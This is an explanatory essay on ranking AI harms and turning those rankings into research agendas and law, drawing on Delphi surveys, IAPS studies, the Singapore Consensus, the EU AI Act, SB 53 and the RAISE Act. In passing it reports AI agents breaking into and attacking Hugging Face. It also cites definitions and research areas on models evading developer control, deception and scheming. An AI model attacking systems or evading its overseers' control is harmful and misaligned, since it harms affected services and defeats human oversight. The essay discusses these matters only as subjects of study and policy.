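On the decisive path, the catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as an action by a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. Kasirzadeh treats this as the conventional view and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as one decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. On the accumulative path, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. None of them looks existential by itself.

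Saeri and colleagues describe a mechanism, taken from a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" by Kulveit and colleagues, that would fit the accumulative path. Ordinary people have some power because economies need their work, companies need them as customers and governments need their consent. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose their force. Each step could look like ordinary news about jobs or automation, and there might be no particular day when anyone took control.

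A hypothetical example shows how a ranking can miss harm that accumulates. Suppose AI does five units of damage a year to a society's institutions, people repair three units a year, and the institutions collapse when the damage reaches 20. The net damage is two units a year, so they collapse after ten years. If each year's damage were scored separately, it would be rated minor every year, even the tenth. If a government program to reduce present harms halved the annual damage to 2.5 units, repair would outpace the damage and the program would prevent a catastrophe.

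In the same model, a supporter of this view would have to prove that new damage outpaces repair. If people can repair six units a year, the five units of new damage never accumulate. Many present harms may be like this. A company that compensates the women its software rejected, and then replaces the software, leaves little damage behind. The distinction is therefore a good reason to check whether each social harm makes the next harm more likely or harder to repair, rather than to move every social harm to the top of the list.

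A survey can also miss harm that builds up over time. Saeri and colleagues suspect that their severity thresholds were easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change. Experts may therefore have underestimated catastrophes that develop slowly, but not sudden ones.

### Two literatures that seldom meet

The division between sudden catastrophes and present harms roughly matches the one between AI safety and AI ethics, two research fields that compete for attention and funding. In their comparison of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much each field's papers engage with the other field. For the safety papers, about half of the total, they started with a mostly peer-reviewed set they had gathered for a 2025 review and added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The search ended in July 2025.

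A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores determined which of four groups each paper went into.

| Group | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or mention it only in passing | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without examining how they conflict | 72 |
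| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and look for shared problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's approach | 32 |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers are confrontational. Some argue that attention to future existential threats hides the harm today's systems are doing. Others argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. The study illustrates this second argument with a paper from 2022. The argument looks weaker for the most advanced systems now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

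The 95.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts papers that have no reason to mention them, such as one that proves a theorem about noisy data. The study makes no comparison with other neighboring fields, which may ignore each other just as much.

The scoring was also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers, their agreement with the model was low (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement. Only 100 of the 272 papers were randomly sampled from those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, its true error rate on such papers could be as high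 as 3%, which would mean about another 100 papers engage with the other field.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact, but both worry about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their work overlaps most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Papers that connect the two fields often apply a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to the ethical question of which preferences should count. In more confrontational papers, researchers doubt that such contested values can be combined into one target.

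About a fifth of the disengaged papers discuss technical robustness, meaning whether systems keep working when conditions change or somebody attacks them, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. This gap matters for a joint ranking because safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalized groups. If a ministry ranks toxicity and discrimination separately and funds a separate team for each, one team could undo the other's work.

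Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control as points on one continuum, in which people lose power over decisions that affect them. A rejected applicant who can't challenge a hiring program and a government that can't shut down an AI system have both lost such power. The continuum could help researchers share methods, such as better ways to contest or reverse an automated decision. But a ministry setting safety priorities couldn't use it to work out how many such rejections would be as bad as one loss of control.

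### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Much of the hostility between the fields comes from the belief that attention is limited, so each warning about extinction leaves less concern for people AI is harming now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this belief with the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The study had 10,800 participants, according to an announcement by Hoes quoted in the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

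The experiments showed people apocalyptic warnings about AI and tested whether they remained concerned about present dangers. Participants did remain concerned, and consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present problems.

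The essay argues that worries about AI usually reinforce one another, and that Hoes is credible because she dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom" in the same announcement, so any bias she had ran against the result. That is true of the finding that warnings don't distract people, but not of the finding that people care more about present harms, which someone with her opinion might hope to see.

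The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that frightening stories about the future make people forget present harms. They can't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage. They also measured public opinion, not how ministers divide a fixed number of meetings or foundations divide a fixed budget. A grant for research on misaligned systems can leave less money for research on hiring software even if every voter cares about both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding, and they list its influence on the divide as an open question.

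Warnings about extinction may also be less effective than campaigners hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI, report that campaigns based on existential risk haven't produced lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who fears catastrophe might therefore win more support by talking about present harms, but that support could lead to a law on companion chatbots that does nothing about pathogens.

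## From a ranked list of harms to a research agenda

An official who has decided how to weigh biased hiring against pandemics still has to decide what to fund, because some of the worst harms already have good remedies that few people apply, while others need research before anyone can do much about them.

### Harms that need a remedy applied

A harm has priority for action if people should reduce it now with existing methods, and priority for research if the methods for reducing it are missing or too weak. The chatbot that gives wrong doses has both. In the invented hospital, a pharmacist's checks prevented most of the injuries, and hiring more pharmacists takes no new science. But nobody knows how to build a language model that never states a false dose, so that would require research.

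*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains a clearer example. It came out of a May 2026 conference and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The document describes the science of preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material and fake nude images as comparatively mature. Detection tools exist, and the main obstacle is that companies haven't agreed on standards or adopted them widely. A ministry that ranked this harm first and then funded another detection study would do little for the victims.

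Some research on this harm is still necessary because people can retrain openly released models to remove their safeguards, and developers need safeguards that survive retraining. The ministry therefore has to separate the part of the harm that has a working remedy from the part that still needs one.

The same document states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, when a harm ranks high in severity, that will often be a reason to enforce good practice rather than to fund more studies.

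### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Foundations often compare problems using three quantities.

- Scale is how much harm would disappear if somebody solved the whole problem.
- Tractability is how much the risk falls for a given addition of effort. In the formula below, the addition is a percentage of the effort already under way.
- Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the risk. The smaller the current budget, the larger the percentage that an extra dollar adds to it.

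Multiplying them gives the benefit of an extra dollar:

benefit per extra dollar = (harm avoided ÷ share of the risk removed) × (share of the risk removed ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the harm avoided per extra dollar. The table shows this calculation for an extra $1 million. All the inputs are invented.

| | Engineered pathogens | Medical errors | Companion chatbots |
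|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: expected deaths over ten years | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability: share of the risk that 10% more effort removes | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Spending already planned | $1 billion | $50 million | $10 million |
| Neglectedness: increase in effort from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.01% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Deaths avoided | 10 | 80 | 30 |

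Pathogens cause the most expected deaths but rank last, because $1 million adds little to a large budget. Medical errors rank first, although they are neither the largest problem nor the most neglected.

The ranking depends heavily on tractability, which is hard to estimate. If 10% more effort removed 10% of the pathogen risk instead of 1%, the same $1 million would avoid 100 deaths and pathogens would rank first. An official could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the tractability of a kind of attack that has never happened.

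The result also applies only to the next $1 million. If the ministry doubled spending on medical errors, a further $1 million would increase that spending by half as large a percentage. Even if tractability stayed the same, it would avoid fewer than 40 deaths.

The formula ranks uses of money in general, so it doesn't show whether the money should go to research. The best use of $1 million to reduce medical errors might be to pay pharmacists. To choose between paying pharmacists and funding research, the official needs to estimate tractability separately for each.

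### Why the Delphi scenarios can't supply tractability

The Delphi study's mitigation scenario is not enough to compare how tractable the harms are, because Saeri and colleagues gave it no budget. The scenario lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, but the better buy depends on what each reduction would cost. Weapons and cyberattacks would be much better if the 10 points cost $50 billion and the 9 points cost $5 billion, and dangerous capabilities would be better if those costs were reversed.

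The scenarios also compare the results of two whole programs, while the formula requires the effect of a small addition to current effort. The cheapest measures may account for most of the fall, so a program's average effect can be a poor estimate of the effect of the next $1 million.

Finally, the experts imagined practical measures, so the falls in estimated risk mostly reflect what action could achieve. The risk that remains after mitigation may be a better guide to where research is needed, but it can also mislead. For example, a government may fail to prevent a concentration of power because it lacks the votes rather than the knowledge.

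### The argument that maps guide research

People who build taxonomies of AI harms often hope that researchers will use them to decide what to study. This hope rests on an argument with four premises.

1. The map is complete enough that no important subject is missing.
2. A cell with little in it (few papers, say) is neglected.
3. A cell that is both neglected and severe deserves more effort.
4. Funders and researchers will respond when they see such a cell.

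If all four are true, better maps will lead to better research.

The gaps in taxonomies of harm are a reason to doubt that any map is complete. Maps of research have a further problem, because they can show that a subject has no papers only if somebody has already named the subject. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, avoided this by taking their categories from research agendas and experts before they sorted any papers. Two of their 11 categories had no papers, and both would have been missing from the table if they had built the categories from the papers.

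That is good practice, and it makes completeness less of a worry for subjects that someone has proposed, but it can't help with those nobody has thought of.

### Whether few papers mean neglect

Delaney's team at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to know which research other funders could leave to the companies. They found 80 papers on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that fitted best.

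| Category | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1% |
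| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% |

These figures are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it covers incentives as well as paper counts. Companies keep some research private, perhaps to avoid helping competitors or attackers, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They named three categories that had few papers and weak incentives: safety by design, deliberately built examples of misalignment, and multi-agent safety.

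Control had no papers either, but it wasn't on that list. According to a later IAPS report, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed control research by May 2025. A funder who treated the two empty categories alike could have paid for work that companies were about to take up anyway. Delaney and colleagues warn that their paper isn't enough to identify good funding opportunities, because it doesn't assess how promising each approach is.

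*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The team also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

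Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, after an adjustment for the number of authors from each institution. Six company papers and 16 university papers concerned behavioral risks such as persuasion, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed products.

The figures support a weaker conclusion because the count could be too low or too high. The search terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which would miss an abstract that mentions only patients and doctors. The count also includes papers unrelated to safety. The team classified 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The near-absence of work on addiction is more convincing, since Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost nothing on it at AI conferences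 either.

The number of papers on a subject can also grow while its share stays the same. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that leading AI conferences published about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. A subject that stayed at 1% of these would have grown from about six papers to more than 20. The formula for neglectedness uses the amount of effort a subject gets rather than its share of the total, so this growth matters.

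The choice of publications also matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 2.5% of them come from ethics and society conferences. The percentage of these papers that address a harm mostly reflects how much machine learning researchers study it, so a harm that sociologists study would look neglected.

### Cells that nobody can fill yet

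Some subjects have few papers because outsiders can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies can see how millions of people use their products, while independent researchers rely on press reports and a few collections of old chats. The companies also have reasons not to publish evidence of harm from their products, since lawyers could use it in court.

If the problem is access to data, a university with a new grant for studying addictive chatbots will still lack the records it needs. Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered system in which verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. A funder might do more good by paying for a secure way to share data than by paying for ten more studies without it.

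For some harms, nobody knows what a good study would look like. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) helps to identify them by sorting benchmarks according to whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. The paper also reports systematic imbalances in what the benchmarks cover. If people understand a risk but have no test for it, someone can write the test. For a risk that people are aware of but don't understand, it makes more sense to give a small grant to look for a method before funding a large testing program.

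It therefore helps officials to ask what a researcher would do with the money in the first year. Following 5,000 users and comparing them with similar people who use chatbots less is a plan, even if the results would take a decade. When nobody has a plan, a large budget may not be well spent, even if the harm is severe and neglected.

### Asking specialists what research would help

Counting papers doesn't measure tractability, so IAPS asked researchers to estimate it. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. For each area they knew, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

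- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These areas came out on top:

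| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
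| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The score has no separate term for neglectedness, but the tractability statement may already reflect it. The statement concerns a fixed sum of money, so a respondent who took it literally would have considered how much an extra $10 million adds to existing work. Multiplying the score by neglectedness would then count it twice.

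Multiplying these ratings is harder to defend because, like the Delphi severity scores, they are ordinal. An area that could prevent a million deaths and one that could prevent a thousand might both get a 5 for importance.

The order is also fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be analysed. The 15 areas listed as most promising were supposed to score at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two scored lower on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional, which seems right. The results for monitoring AI agents, which nine people rated, and detecting hidden abilities, which 16 rated, are safer to rely on than the result for the top area.

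The survey is most useful where its ratings for importance and tractability differ. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Getting a model to reveal what it knows scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. A map that showed only severity and neglect would mark both as good targets, but respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programs for such areas, particularly in security. That may be right, but the survey included no question about what $100 million would do.

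### Methods that serve several harms

Another problem with using a map of harms as a research agenda is that some research applies to several harms. A test that catches a model hiding its abilities might reveal skill in hacking, biology or manipulation. If a funder divides the budget by harm, it isn't clear which part should pay for the test. The IAPS survey avoided this problem by asking about research areas instead of harms.

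*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research by task into three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It doesn't rank the research within each area. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. Its note for policymakers links the research tasks to seven policy areas, most of them kinds of harm, and the same tasks recur across these areas.

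| Research task | Policy areas that list it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring AI use across society | Cyber misuse, child safety, mental health, AI agents, open-weight models, loss of control |
| Evaluating AI systems | Cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, mental health, AI agents, loss of control |
| Safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download | Cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, open-weight models |
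| Filtering training data | Biological and chemical security, child safety, open-weight models |

When funders divide a budget by harm, they can reject the best project. Suppose a new evaluation method costs $5 million and would prevent 20 deaths from each of five harms, for a total of 100 deaths, or 20 per $1 million. Each harm has its own office, which pays only for projects that prevent at least ten deaths per $1 million. Each office counts only the 20 deaths from its own harm, calculates that the project would prevent four per $1 million, and turns it down.

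General methods are not always better. It is easy to claim that a method will help with everything, but this may be false for particular harms. Filtering abuse images out of training data removes little that anyone wants a model to learn, but filtering out weapons knowledge may also remove biology that doctors need. Someone still has to estimate the benefit for each harm before adding the benefits together.

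Comparing an agenda sorted by task with a list of harms can also reveal gaps. Of the five risks that stayed above 10% in the Delphi mitigation scenario, three have no policy area of their own in the 2026 document: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The section on AI agents in the economy concerns reliability and security, not lost jobs. The gap is understandable because the document leaves out policy research, and better software may do little about unemployment. But a government that adopted the document as its whole research plan would omit some of the harms that experts fear most.

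### From harms to remedies

A table matching each harm to its known remedies would help the official separate harms that call for action from those that call for research. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) provides the remedies half of such a table. It extracts 831 mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from 13 documents and sorts 98% of them into 23 subcategories within four categories.

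| Category | Example | Share of mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Protection for whistleblowers | 30% |
| Technical and security | Safeguards against the theft of a model | 12% |
| Operational process | Testing and auditing | 36% |
| Transparency and accountability | Reports of incidents | 21% |

Seven of the 13 documents explicitly match their mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly, and four don't. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues call a full mapping "a critical next step". They tried grouping mitigations by the risk each one addresses, but they could place more of them when they grouped them by both the stage of a system's life and whether they target the technology or human behavior. This is further evidence that mitigations don't sort neatly by harm.

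Counts of mitigations in this taxonomy are no better a guide to neglect than counts of risks. Only nine of the 831 mitigations, or 1%, concern aligning models with human values and intentions. The team wonders whether such rare subcategories are neglected or just seldom mentioned. For alignment, the second seems more likely, because 39% of the company papers IAPS counted were about making better use of human feedback, a central method of alignment. A funder who saw only the mitigation taxonomy might have thought that almost no one was working on alignment.

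The taxonomy also doesn't cover how well the mitigations work, what they cost or how they affect one another. An official can use it to find options for reducing a harm, but not to judge how tractable the harm is.

For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles on AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. About 40% of the labels they assigned fell outside the MIT categories, so they added four: restrictions on a system, legal action, financial measures, and "avoidance and denial".

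The new categories show how much a scheme built from published advice can miss. However, the extended taxonomy includes responses that aren't remedies, such as denying responsibility, which doesn't reduce any risk. A record of what people did after an incident also isn't evidence that their response worked. If 500 companies suspended a product after an accident, a researcher would still have to find out whether accidents became rarer or less serious.

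The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects its data on risks, incidents, laws and mitigations. Its guidance is to separate mitigations from evidence that they work. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, shows a simple way to start. It codes countermeasures using the 23 MIT subcategories and records whether researchers have only proposed each one, have designed or implemented it, or have evaluated it.

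That extra column would let the official distinguish remedies that have tested well and need adoption from those that are only proposals and need research. The next step would be to add costs and measured effects, which will take much longer to collect than another list.

### Whether anyone has changed course

The last premise of the argument is that funders and researchers will respond to what a map shows. Many people use the maps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users. On the same page, Credo AI, an AI governance company, says the repository gave it a structured starting point for its own risk taxonomy. The page also claims that researchers use the work to find underexplored risks, but it doesn't name a project that began this way.

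The 2025 Singapore Consensus lists the MIT repository and a DeepMind taxonomy among more than a dozen sources for its research proposals. These citations show that taxonomies were used in setting a research agenda, but they don't show that the taxonomies changed any of its priorities.

Popchanovska and colleagues say that MIT's call to map risks to mitigations motivated their method. This is the closest thing to a direct effect, but it is one team's account of its own choice, and they might have studied incident reports anyway.

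None of these publications names a funder or laboratory that changed its plans because of a map, so the claim that maps redirect research has not yet been documented. There may be unpublicized cases, since funders seldom explain their decisions in detail.

Funding can match a published set of priorities without having been influenced by it. The IAPS survey, published in May 2025, rated work on hidden abilities highly. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had already invited proposals on whether models can hide dangerous behavior, through a $40 million program that closed to applications in April. Someone who compared only the survey and the later grants could easily conclude that the survey led to them.

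Events may shape research agendas more than taxonomies do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus attributes its new area on societal resilience to the growth in misuse and malfunctions over the previous year, and does not mention a gap in any taxonomy.

Multi-agent safety is the best argument that funders should have taken these maps more seriously. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it and little reason for companies to start. In 2025, the specialists in the IAPS survey ranked every multi-agent area in the top 30 and gave tests of such systems a tractability score above 4. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face. By then the problem had looked severe, neglected and tractable for at least a year, and spending $10 million on research would have been a cheap way to learn more about it. One good warning doesn't prove that the maps usually identify the right gaps,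 and nobody knows whether more research would have prevented the attack.

A better test of influence would begin before funders award grants. A map's publishers could choose 20 neglected subjects with similar numbers of papers, publicize a random ten of them to funders, and compare the grants for both groups three years later. The sample would be small, and funders might hear about the other ten, but a large difference would be better evidence of influence than citation counts.

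## How laws and company safety policies use lists of harms

Unlike funders, who can ignore a list of neglected harms, companies have to follow a list that a legislature has written into law. Someone must decide whether a product belongs in a legal category, and the answer determines what the company must do. If two regulators classify the same chatbot differently, one may require months of testing and the other nothing, whereas the same disagreement between researchers would only slightly change a percentage in a paper. Harms that the law leaves out may also go unexamined, because compliance staff work through the listed categories and are seldom paid to look for others.

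### The EU's tiers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts most AI systems by how people use them. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes four tiers.

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these uses, which include social scoring and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things.
- High risk: companies may sell systems for uses such as screening job applicants, but only with risk management, good data, activity logs and human oversight.
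- Transparency risk: chatbots have to disclose that they are machines, and deepfakes need labels.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and most other systems carry no duties.

The tiers depend more on a product's purpose than on the damage it could do. A general chatbot that gives a father the wrong dose for his toddler is in the transparency tier, so its maker mainly has to ensure that he knows he is talking to a machine. If a company sold the same model for medical diagnosis, which Irigoyen and colleagues list as a high-risk use, it would have much greater obligations, even though the same mistake would injure the child just as badly.

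Under the amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that only add convenience or efficiency don't count. The change keeps trivial features out of the high-risk tier, but it makes the provider's stated purpose more important, which gives companies a reason to describe their products carefully. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game such definitions, and that general-purpose models don't fit neatly into one category.

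The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The online legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that not all of the Act was delayed, since the existing bans stayed in force and the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten.

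The delay was mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*, Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla had predicted that compliance would depend on such follow-up work. This is because, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* explains, a duty to ensure "accuracy" or "fairness" assumes that someone can turn those words into measurements. Developing those measurements is taking years, whereas adding hiring tools to the high-risk list took one line of law.

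### Four named risks and a search for others

Sorting by use doesn't work for a model with thousands of uses, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. They can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, and most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

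That chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others.

1. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It examines their characteristics, such as how fast the harm could spread and which abilities of the model could cause it.
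3. It decides which of them are systemic, then develops scenarios for each one.

The code's examples of what a search might find include discrimination, damage to mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power.

An open-ended search is better than a closed list because nobody has to amend the code when a new danger appears. But the developer runs the search, and each extra risk it finds means more work, so it has an incentive to find few. The people who judged why a car wouldn't start had no such incentive, and they still gave too little weight to "all other problems". Regulators can therefore expect the four named risks to get most of the attention.

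### Twelve risks, fifty people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It covers risks that this technology creates or makes worse, and lists twelve of them alphabetically:

- information or abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
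- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias or homogenization;
- human-AI configuration, which includes overreliance;
- information integrity;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, such as flaws in software from suppliers.

The list in NIST's profile mixes hazards, harms and conditions, but it suits the profile's purpose of suggesting about 200 voluntary precautions. NIST wanted existing evidence for each entry, so it left out speculative risks from future systems, including loss of control.

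Politics can also change what an official list contains. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk framework. Three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) are close to those subjects. A company that takes its checklist from the government may stop looking for harms that are removed from it, even though removing them doesn't make them less likely.

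California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only extreme outcomes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
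- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law requires developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing this kind of risk, but it doesn't ban models that pose it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. AgentScout's *AI Governance Gap Widens* reports that the governor signed amendments to the act on March 27, 2026. The amendments largely replaced New York's definitions with California's, including its threshold of 50 people. New York requires developers to report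 serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

Like the Delphi study's thresholds, these imply a dollar value for each casualty. Fifty casualties for $1 billion is $20 million each, twice the value in New York's original bill and about 200 times the value at the bottom of the Delphi study's catastrophic level. The states count serious injuries as well as deaths, so their value is even higher relative to the Delphi study's.

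The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. The hypothetical medical chatbot injures 50 people a month, or 600 a year, but in hundreds of separate incidents, and giving a wrong dose isn't one of the three listed behaviors. SB 53 would therefore never require its developer to plan for those injuries, though product liability law might still apply.

### China's list by source

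The Eticas paper notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, sorts risks by their source, unlike schemes based on the kind of harm. Its three groups are flaws in the technology, dangers from using it, and indirect effects on society, the environment and ethics. Its subjects include unreliable output, weapons knowledge, loss of control, employment and dependence on humanlike chatbots. The framework also proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, how widely people use it and in what setting.

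The framework is guidance, but other rules are legally binding. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security evaluation for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. This requirement mostly concerns political influence, so it might not cover a dangerous medical chatbot with little influence.

The table shows where four familiar cases fit. The EU tiers and the code have separate columns because they impose different duties.

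| Case | EU tiers | EU code | NIST profile | California and New York | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose from a general chatbot | Transparency | Only if the developer's search finds it | Confabulation | No | Unreliable output |
| Biased hiring tool | High risk | Only if the search finds it | Harmful bias | No | Bias |
| Pathogen designed with AI | No tier | Always | Weapons | Yes, above the threshold | Weapons knowledge |
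| Mass unemployment | No tier | Only if the search finds it | No | No | Employment |

The "no" for biased hiring in California refers only to SB 53. The state's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025. A harm left out of one list may therefore still be illegal, and someone may still be responsible for preventing it.

### A thousand governance documents

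MIT and the think tank CSET have tried to compare such texts on a much larger scale. Their April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and similar texts that directly address AI.

CSET's earlier post, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score how well every document covered each of the 24 MIT subdomains. A score of 1 meant no coverage, and 2 meant a brief mention without specific measures. A score of 3, or "good" coverage, required clear and detailed measures, usually at least a paragraph.

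The most covered risks were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm had the least coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the well-covered risks may fit more easily into established areas of regulation.

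*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table gives its figures for the five risks the Delphi experts rated most severe, with system security for comparison.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
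| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |
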